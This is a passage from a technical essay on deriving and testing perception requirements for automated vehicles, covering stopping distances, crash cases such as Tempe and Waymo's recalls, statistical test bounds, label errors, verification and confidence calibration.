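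Real detectors fall in between. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 the network misses the person in every frame, perhaps because they are carrying a large sheet of plywood, and that all other misses are independent. The car then misses about one person in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit. If the developers fixed every such case, the single-frame miss rate would fall only from 10% to about 9.9%. If they fixed all the other misses instead, the single-frame rate would fall to 0.1%, but the car would still miss one person in 1,000.

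A developer who tries to improve the frame score may therefore spend years on misses that hardly matter. A faster camera doesn't help much, because the extra frames show the same sheet of plywood. The limit has to apply to the whole encounter and specify the last moment at which a detection still counts.

### How distance and delay share one allowance

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, needs a time $\rho$ before its brakes act, and then slows at a rate $b$. It has to detect the obstacle from a distance of at least

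$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car travels 10 metres before it brakes and 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs about 43 metres to stop. If the software takes another 0.3 seconds to confirm the detection, the car needs 6 metres more. With only 43 metres available, it would then hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

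| Speed and braking | No hesitation | 0.3 s of hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road, 6 m/s² | 43 m | 49 m |
| 20 m/s, wet road, 4 m/s² | 60 m | 66 m |
| 15 m/s, wet road, 4 m/s² | 36 m | 40 m |

In rain, the car needs to detect obstacles from farther away, but its cameras have a shorter range. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s more than makes up for the wet road in this example. Engineers can meet the safety goal with better perception, a quicker response, stronger brakes or a lower speed, so how good perception has to be depends on the other three. Position errors can also reduce the distance left for braking. If the software places the obstacle 3 metres too far away and brakes at the last possible moment, the car stops 3 metres too far forward.

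### Computing the requirement backwards from the controller

A formal method can do this calculation for every situation in a model of the car and its surroundings. It starts with the set of states in which the car has collided. It then adds every state from which the controller will enter this set at the next step, whatever the perception output, and repeats until there are no more states to add. Each state outside the final set has at least one perception output that keeps the car outside it, and the method lists all such outputs for each state. These lists are the requirement for perception, and they supply the guarantee $G$ in the contract of assumptions and guarantees.

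In the stopping example, suppose perception reports every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 metres, and the obstacle becomes visible at 60 metres. The controller brakes after the first detection and keeps braking. Nine reports arrive in time for the car to stop, at 60, 58 and so on down to 44 metres. If every earlier report has missed the obstacle, a miss at 46 metres is still acceptable because the next report also arrives in time, but a miss at 44 metres leads to a collision. The requirement is therefore at least one detection in these nine reports.

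The requirement on perception depends on the controller. If the software waits for three detections in a row, perception has to deliver all three by 44 metres. If it releases the brakes whenever a report shows an empty road, even a single miss during braking can use up the remaining margin. Rueß and Burton similarly ask engineers to align the tolerable uncertainty of a trained model with the other components. If another team changes the planner, the perception team may need to recheck a detector that has already passed.

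In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied backward derivation to an experimental aircraft-taxiing system. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off, and a controller steers accordingly. The researchers left the network out of the analysis and computed the weakest assumption about its behaviour under which the aircraft stays safe. The assumption is the weakest because it allows the output sequences of every network that would be safe in this system. Developers can derive training and testing requirements from it.

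*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a related paper by many of the same researchers, works forwards instead. It replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network reports each value for each true position, then calculates how likely the whole system is to break its safety rules. This closed-loop analysis includes effects that separate images cannot show, such as a wrong estimate steering the aircraft off the centre line, so that the next image shows the taxiway from a less familiar angle. However, the model draws a new random error from the table at every step, much like the independent frames above. The calculation would therefore underestimate the danger of a long skid mark that misled the network in fifty images in a row.

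### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at 45 mph, about 20 m/s, with a human operator on board to supervise it. NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
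|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
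| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The sensors detected her early and the system tracked her until the crash, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test that counted missed objects. The failure was in the predicted path. The software based its predictions on an object's recent positions and on a goal that depended on the object's class, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and then often treated her as stationary, although she was walking towards the car's lane throughout. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

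Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. Under these constraints, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop. To stop in time, the software had to recognise that the pedestrian was in the car's path a little over two seconds before impact, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before.

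At that point the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms and the violent manoeuvres they would cause. The pause began only when a collision was already unavoidable within the braking limits. A real obstacle is harder to avoid after another second, so waiting could help only if the alarm was false, the obstacle moved, the software found a way round it or the operator took over. The design also did not allow full braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

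The other protections had also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. Uber had designed its system to switch off Volvo's emergency braking in autonomous mode, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are a best case.

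The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. This complacency undermines the allocation chain, which treats the failure rate of the other protections as fixed. If engineers halve the misses but supervisors become twice as likely to overlook the ones that remain, the collision rate doesn't change.

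After the crash, Uber kept each object's earlier positions when its classification changed, removed the pause and let braking build up four times faster. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's test of the newer software on the recorded sensor data. The software classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, knowing what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings. The company also reported no rise in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

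### Construction zones and the problem of attribution

After a failure, engineers who have given each component an allowance need to know which one exceeded it. Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones shows how difficult that can be. According to the NHTSA recall report, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on two days in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving and introduced countermeasures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

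The company attributes the behaviour to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Seven cars were involved, so both errors may have occurred, either in different cars or in the same one. The field for the cause is blank in the filing.

In principle, engineers can distinguish perception errors from planning errors by replaying the recordings with a correct description of the construction zone. If the planner still drives in, its priorities are wrong; otherwise, the fault was in perception. This is harder when perception software reports probabilities, as it often does. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the cones close the lane and a 30% chance of debris in the lane beside it. The planner may enter the closed lane because the 60% estimate was too low or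 because it gave the debris too much weight. Correcting either would prevent the error, so the recording alone doesn't show which was wrong.

Waymo's remedy addresses both possible causes, a perception error and a planning mistake. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority, and the car slows down when it detects that it might be in one. The lower speed gives perception more time and makes a planning mistake less dangerous.

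### Misses against needless braking

Engineers can derive the limit on false detections in a similar way. Suppose they allow another $10^{-7}$ collisions an hour from needless braking, and one in 1,000 needless emergency stops causes a rear-end collision. The car may then make $10^{-4}$ such stops an hour, or one every 10,000 hours. If perception produces ten reports a second, that allows one needless stop per 360 million reports. Requiring several detections in a row before braking makes this rate easier to reach, but a car moving at 20 m/s travels 6 metres during a 0.3-second wait.

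Suppose a more sensitive setting cuts missed objects from $10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per encounter but raises needless stops tenfold. Collisions from misses fall from $10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour, while rear-end collisions rise from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, so the total is about five times higher. But hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than a rear-end collision, and engineers have to decide how much worse before they can choose a setting. The sensitive setting is better if they count hitting a pedestrian as more than about 11 times as bad.

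A federal inquiry into Tesla shows how much the safety effect of a false detection depends on what the car does next. NHTSA opened the inquiry into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars in February 2022, after drivers complained that their cars braked for no reason with cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance function switched on. The agency closed it on June 29, 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the announcement on July 2. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 incidents but no collisions.

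The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Suppose a car loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and the driver behind slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by $6.7 \times 1.5$, or about 10 metres. If the first car stopped completely from 30 m/s, the gap would shrink by 45 metres. A brief slowdown therefore mainly endangers tailgaters, but a complete stop, like those in the complaints about Freightliner trucks, can also endanger drivers who kept a reasonable distance.

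NHTSA closed the inquiry, citing the low demonstrated hazard, but added that this was not a finding that no defect exists. After Tesla changed the software in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The fall suggests that the updates worked, although complaints also rose and fell with publicity. The document doesn't report whether the updated cars miss more real obstacles, so it doesn't show whether Tesla improved perception or just made it less sensitive.

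Tesla drivers also typically ended the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so it needs a stricter limit on false detections or a gentler response to them. Accident counts are only partly useful for setting that limit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but 24 of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where stopping was correct. To estimate how often needless braking causes a collision, engineers also need to know how often the cars braked needlessly without being hit.

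### Children whom no sensor can detect

Perception cannot meet any detection limit for a person who is completely hidden. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

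NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day, the nearby school and the children around it. This question concerns the car's behaviour before the girl appeared, whereas Waymo's reply, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), covers what the car did afterwards. Waymo states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 to under 6 mph before contact. The company calculates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

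*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) traces the 14 mph figure to the company's older model of a human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system* that this model copies the automated car's behaviour up to the start of the conflict, so the simulated human also approaches the queue at 17 mph. The comparison is fair evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it cannot answer NHTSA's question, because a careful person might have been driving more slowly. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model that can also represent how a driver anticipates risks, but the company published no Santa Monica result from that model.

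Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened at a lower speed. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Between 17 and 6 mph, that reduction is $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. A car that started below $\sqrt{253}$, or about 15.9 mph, would therefore have stopped before reaching her, provided she appeared when it was at the same spot. At 15 mph, the speed limit 12 metres earlier, it would probably not have touched her. This estimate relies on hindsight and doesn't show that 17 mph was careless.

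For people hidden from view, the derivation has to produce a limit on the car's speed. If a child could step out 3 metres ahead of a car that needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s², the car can stop in time only below about 20 km/h. RSS, the formal model of safe driving, also requires caution where visibility is limited. Slowing to 20 km/h beside every parked vehicle would be impractical in most cities, so engineers have to decide where a hidden child is likely enough to justify slowing down. The perception system then has to recognise signs of those places, such as a crossing guard or a queue of cars letting children out, and its errors in recognising these signs need limits as well.

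## Testing learned perception against those limits

Once engineers have derived a limit, such as one miss in 100,000 dangerous encounters, they have to show that the trained network stays within it. With conventional software, part of the evidence comes from reading the code. A reviewer can compare the line that computes a braking distance with its requirement, and when a test fails, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line. A neural network has millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that recognise a pedestrian. There is also no detailed specification to check them against because, as Burton notes, the training data take its place.

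Engineers therefore test the network on a sample of situations for which they know the right answer and count the errors. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that one failed test cannot show that such a system is defective, because every network gets some inputs wrong and only the rate matters. That is true when the question is whether the rate is acceptable, but a single failure can still reveal a hazard. If a network misses a child in plain daylight, engineers should look for similar cases before calculating the error rate.

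### How many failure-free tests a limit requires

Suppose a network fails each test with probability $p$ and the tests are independent. It gets through $n$ tests without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is at or above the limit $\alpha$, that probability is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. Engineers want such a lucky run to have a probability of no more than some small $\delta$, so they need

$$(1-\alpha)^n \leq \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

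This is the zero-failure bound. With $\delta = 0.05$, which corresponds to 95% confidence, it gives these numbers:

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

For a small limit $\alpha$, the bound is about $3/\alpha$ samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses it to show that sampling alone is impractical at a limit of one in a billion. Even a limit of one in 100,000 is hard to test, because it requires about 300,000 dangerous encounters, and a car that has one every ten hours would need about three million hours of driving to collect them.

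These numbers also assume the best case, in which the network never fails a test. If it fails once, the engineers need about 474,000 tests to support the same claim. A network that only just meets the limit will almost certainly not pass. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A manufacturer that wants a good chance of passing therefore has to build a network with a failure rate far below the limit.

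Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of reliability. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all slightly too unreliable, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64%. Reusing the same data is usually worse, because the developer can fix only the failures that appear in it. The calculation also assumes that the failure probability is constant, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing surroundings can alter it.

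### Why video frames are not separate tests

The bound applies to independent units, pieces of test data whose outcomes do not depend on one another. Consecutive camera frames are not independent, because a network that misses the pedestrian with the plywood in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 300,000 frames in less than nine hours, but these amount to fewer than 300,000 independent units.

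Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained lidar detectors on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and tested whether a limit on wrong detections that held in one condition also held in another, such as rain or greater distance. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Patel and Jung had ample data for a limit of 1% when they counted frames, and 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. When they counted whole recordings instead, only five did, all at a looser limit of 10% included just for exploration.

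The truth may lie somewhere between the two counts. A rough formula from survey statistics puts the effective number of units at

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ the number in each recording and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same recording. With 40 frames per recording and a correlation of 0.5, the 6,019 frames are worth about 290 independent ones. Patel and Jung leave the estimation of this dependence to future work. They also point out that the effective number could be lower than 150, because some recordings share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

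The encounter is the natural unit for testing a limit on misses per encounter, provided that the encounters don't all come from one street on one evening. Engineers should also assign each recording entirely to either the training set or the test set. If they shuffle the frames before dividing the data, the test set will contain near copies of the training images, a fault listed in ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI safety.

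### How the mix of conditions changes the result

Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in rain. If 5% of the test encounters take place in rain, the overall miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 5\% \approx 0.35\%$$

If the car then operates in a city where 20% of its encounters take place in rain, the rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.1\% + 0.20 \times 5\% = 1.08\%$$

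The same network's miss rate can triple when the mix of inputs changes. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures 94% accuracy and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%, while the mix of cats and dogs in Germany would give 90.7%.

The remedy is to estimate the miss rate $p_c$ separately for each condition $c$ and weight it by $w_c$, the share of encounters in which that condition occurs during operation:

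$$p = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

Engineers can then record far more rain than the car will encounter, which gives them a better estimate for rain without distorting the overall rate. But the weights are also uncertain. If rain accounts for between 15% and 25% of encounters, the overall rate in the example is between 0.84% and 1.33%, even if both miss rates are known exactly. A manufacturer could not tell whether it had met a limit of 1%. Wiesbrock proposes building a probability model of the whole operating domain from the frequency of each condition and the way conditions depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. Others could then inspect the weights, but the weights could still be wrong.

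Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied the separate estimates to a camera-based detector and 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The detector found 65% of the people both overall and on clear days, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure looks precise because it rests on 24,650 people, but hardly any of them were in fog. Combining the separate estimates left the average at 65%, because the weights came from the same images, but the measure of uncertainty was about 21 times as high as for the pooled data.

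Even this probably understates the uncertainty, because the calculation treats every person as an independent trial, and the 22 people in fog may have appeared in just a few images. Errors in sorting the images by weather can also distort the results. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed clear-day results under fog, a small share was enough to make the detector look noticeably better in fog, because 22 observations are easily outweighed.

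A manufacturer can avoid relying on the weights by showing that the network meets the limit in every condition. Patel and Jung note that the network then meets the limit under any mix of conditions, as long as the data for each condition resemble what the car will meet in that condition. This approach requires a much larger test. To have 95% confidence in ten such claims together, engineers can allow each claim a 0.5% probability of error. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters, each condition then requires about 530,000 encounters without a failure.

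### Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far assume that the test data are labelled correctly. People usually do the labelling by drawing boxes around objects, and they make mistakes. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, a test with 300,000 encounters contains about 300 unmarked pedestrians. If the network misses 5% of those, the test fails to count 15 misses, whereas a network exactly at the limit of one miss in 100,000 encounters would be expected to miss only three people in the whole test. If the network does detect an unmarked pedestrian, the test wrongly counts the detection as false.

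*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels of several datasets with checked ones. In KITTI it finds missing or misplaced boxes and wrong classes, mostly for small objects. Objects that look small in a road image are often distant, and a fast car has to detect them early enough to stop. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adds that labelling errors can be concentrated in particular kinds of input, so a low average error rate does not rule out a high rate for those inputs.

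Labellers sometimes disagree because a concept is unclear, not because they are careless. One may mark a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist. Czarnecki and Salay recommend measuring how often labellers disagree and collecting their comments, which can help distinguish unclear definitions from slips. Reviewing every case where the network and the label differ also helps, but it won't find a person whom both missed.

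The definition of an error needs the same scrutiny. Patel and Jung counted a detected car as correct if its box overlapped the labelled box by at least 50%, whereas KITTI's own benchmark requires 70%. Under a stricter rule, some of the same detections would count as errors, so the required overlap should be based on how much position error the vehicle using the detector can tolerate.

### Simulated data

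Synthetic images come with perfect labels, and engineers can generate as many images of foggy evenings as they like. But simulation differs from reality, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) traces this gap to differences in sensor data, the behaviour of other road users, vehicle dynamics and timing. The gap can make the result of a single test wrong and mislead engineers about whether their tests cover enough.

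The factory vision detector in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) was trained entirely on synthetic images. It found 98.5% of objects in synthetic test images but only 75.5% in real ones, so its miss rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. The paper describes the transfer as successful, which may be fair for an assembly line, but a developer who checked only precision would have overlooked the increase in misses.

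In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), the gap for the two best detectors of industrial parts was 4 to 7 percentage points on a measure that accepts roughly placed boxes, and 14 to 16 points on one that also rewards accurate placement. Adding five or fewer real images to the training data closed most of the gap on the lenient measure. So few images are unlikely to do the same for city traffic, which is more varied than a factory's fixed set of parts.

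Both detectors learned only from synthetic images, so these figures do not show how large the gap would be for a network trained on real roads and tested in a simulator. To find out, engineers can rebuild recorded drives in the simulator, run the network on both versions and compare the results encounter by encounter. Comparing totals is not enough, because a network might miss 1% of pedestrians in both versions but miss different people in each. Engineers then could not rely on the simulator to learn what causes the misses.

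### Metrics that only stand in for safety

Recall, the share of real objects that a network finds, is a natural way to measure misses. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, examined how far a single recall figure can be trusted. They trained a network on a German dataset of traffic-sign images and imagined a motorway autopilot that must hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign would be dangerous. The network recognised 470 of 480 test images of construction signs, a recall of 98%.

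They then applied subjective logic, a method of calculating with degrees of belief, which Herd and colleagues also use in *CUBICS*. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no data, $u$ is 1, and it shrinks as results accumulate. The 480 images give $b = 0.975$, $d = 0.021$ and $u = 0.004$. From these values, Herd and Burton calculated a plausible range for recall with a lower end of 95.6%.

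Next they accounted for calibration, which is how well the network's confidence scores match its actual success rate. They multiplied belief and disbelief by their trust in the calibration, about 0.995, and moved the remainder into uncertainty. The lower end fell to 94%. Finally, they discounted the result for conditions missing from the test data. They tried a series of values for the missing share rather than measuring it, and with 10% missing, the lower end dropped to 70%. They conclude that a cautious engineer should assume a recall of at most 94%.

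The experiment shows that the same 98% can rest on strong or weak evidence. The reductions to 94% and 70% come from the discounting rule, not from networks that performed at those levels. Because $u$ stands for a number of observations, raising it from 0.004 to about 0.008 has the same effect as discarding half the test images, and the 10% gap in coverage leaves the equivalent of fewer than 20 images. Whether a gap of that size makes the other results nearly worthless depends on what is missing. Herd and Burton acknowledge that they still need to check how well the results represent actual statistical uncertainty.

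The calculation also ignores that many of the images show the same sign. Stallkamp and colleagues, who built the sign collection, took 30 images of each physical sign as a car approached it, so the 480 images show only 16 construction signs. If each sign is one independent unit, even a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 17%.

Other metrics can stay level while safety gets worse. Patel and Jung used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a detector's uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. It rose slightly, from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain, but with the detector's settings unchanged, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from about 9% to 17%. AUROC did not reflect this increase because it does not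 depend on how common wrong detections are. The study had only 24 rain recordings, which also differed from the others in location and traffic, so rain may not be the whole cause.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Hospitals had the same problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, the electronic health records company that supplies the model, had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63. At the alert setting the study examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

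Because one hospital system could have been an exception, Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared the model's accuracy at nine hospitals in another network. Accuracy varied between them and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer. None of the nine could have predicted the model's accuracy at its own site from a developer's average across a few hospitals.

Later work at Michigan found that much of the model's score came from patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. By then, doctors had often begun tests or treatment, which left traces in the records that the model uses. When the researchers excluded predictions made after tests or treatment had begun,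 the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. A test of a car's pedestrian detector could have the same flaw if it counted as successes any pedestrians recognised too late for the car to brake.

### What formal verification can prove

Sampling does not show what a network does with inputs that nobody tried. Formal verification can cover some of those inputs by proving that a property holds for every input in a defined set. The usual property is stability under small changes, which requires the network to give the same answer for an image $x$ and for every image $x'$ whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

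The proof is easy for a network with a single layer of weights. Suppose "pedestrian" leads the next-best answer by 2 points, and the absolute values of the weights that determine this lead add up to 400. If every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, the lead can shrink by at most 400/255, or about 1.6 points, so the answer cannot change. In a deep network, verification tools calculate such worst-case ranges layer by layer. The ranges are often too wide to show whether the answer can change, so the tools split the problem into smaller cases and try again.

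*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel. The object-detection problems used a cut-down detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels, and they required only that at least one box still identify the object.

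Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One network trained for provable stability classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a tool could prove that the network's correct answer would stay the same when pixels changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The tools also need checking, because eight of the 13 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times.

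A proof covers only the changes that somebody has defined. Fog removes contrast from whole areas of an image, and a person who turns sideways changes thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps. Some of the problems in the competition involve physical changes, such as a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Others attach an image generator to the network, so the proof covers every picture the generator can produce of a vehicle at a certain distance. Tests are again needed to check whether those pictures resemble what a real camera records.

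Verification is more useful when the inputs have a physical meaning. The competition includes networks for aircraft collision avoidance with just five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. An engineer can state the required advice for a whole region of these inputs, and a tool can check the network across that entire region. Nobody can similarly define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

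Engineers can also combine proof with sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers have proved correct except in one region of its inputs. If an input is in that region with probability $w$ and inputs there fail with probability $p_R$, the total failure rate is $w\,p_R$. With $w = 0.01$ and a limit of one failure in 100,000, the rate inside the region may be as high as one in 1,000, so engineers need 2,995 failure-free tests there instead of 300,000. To use this for road scenes, they would need to know which real scenes the proof covers and how often the others occur, but they know neither for camera images.

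### What a test report has to state

An assessor who receives a miss rate for a learned detector needs the following information to judge it:

- the limit under test, in the unit in which engineers derived it, and the exact rule for what counts as an error, including the last moment at which a detection still counts
- the software version, how many versions the developer tried, and whether anyone used the test data to train, adjust or choose among them
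- the independent unit and the number of such units, with the number of frames given separately
- the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate with its confidence level, since zero failures in 300 encounters and in 300,000 both look like a rate of zero
- the result and number of units for each condition, including conditions with too few units to support a claim
- the weights that turn these results into an overall rate, where they came from, and how far the rate moves if they are wrong
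- how often labellers disagreed, and an estimate of how many objects they overlooked, with small and distant ones listed separately
- which tests were simulated or staged, and how their results compared with real counterparts
- whether the sensors had the same type, position and calibration as those on the production car
- the share of correct detections that the software discards, if it rejects uncertain ones to meet a limit on false detections
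- for any formal proof, the exact set of inputs it covers, the tool used, and the evidence that real disturbances stay within that set

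## Acting on uncertainty estimates during operation

Even a network that meets its limit of one miss per 100,000 encounters will eventually miss someone, and testing cannot predict when. Engineers therefore add software that estimates, while the car is driving, how likely the network's current output is to be wrong. If an error seems likely, the car can slow down, take more readings, hand over control or stop.

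The right response depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, which we count as 1 unit of harm. If a person is in the road with probability $p$, the expected harm is $99p$ from driving on and $1-p$ from braking, so the car should brake once $p$ exceeds 1%. Rueß and Burton propose that the car's model of its surroundings include confidence levels for each object's position and motion, and for whether the object exists at all. These levels have to be accurate, because if the software estimates 0.5% when the true probability is 5%, the car drives on when it should brake.

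### The confidence score and its calibration

A classification network computes a score for every class and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the network's confidence in its answer. It is available for every output without extra computation, but the calculation does not ensure that it equals the probability that the answer is right.

A network is calibrated if the two do match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means that

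$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Engineers measure the deviation by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.95, of which 85 are correct. The gaps are 0 and 0.10, so the average gap is 0.05. Despite this small average, the network is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies in the group that the car would rely on most.

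Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of an older design with a newer 110-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence.

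Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number $T$ before the conversion. If "pedestrian" leads the only other class by 4 points, the unscaled confidence is about 98%. With $T = 2$, the lead shrinks to 2 points and the confidence to about 88%. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a separate set of labelled data. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. But the method assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to choose $T$.

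Good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 15% of frames contain a missed object, software that reports 15% for every frame is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the car decide when to slow down. A detector's score is also attached to a detection, so an object that the network misses altogether may have no low score to signal a problem.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

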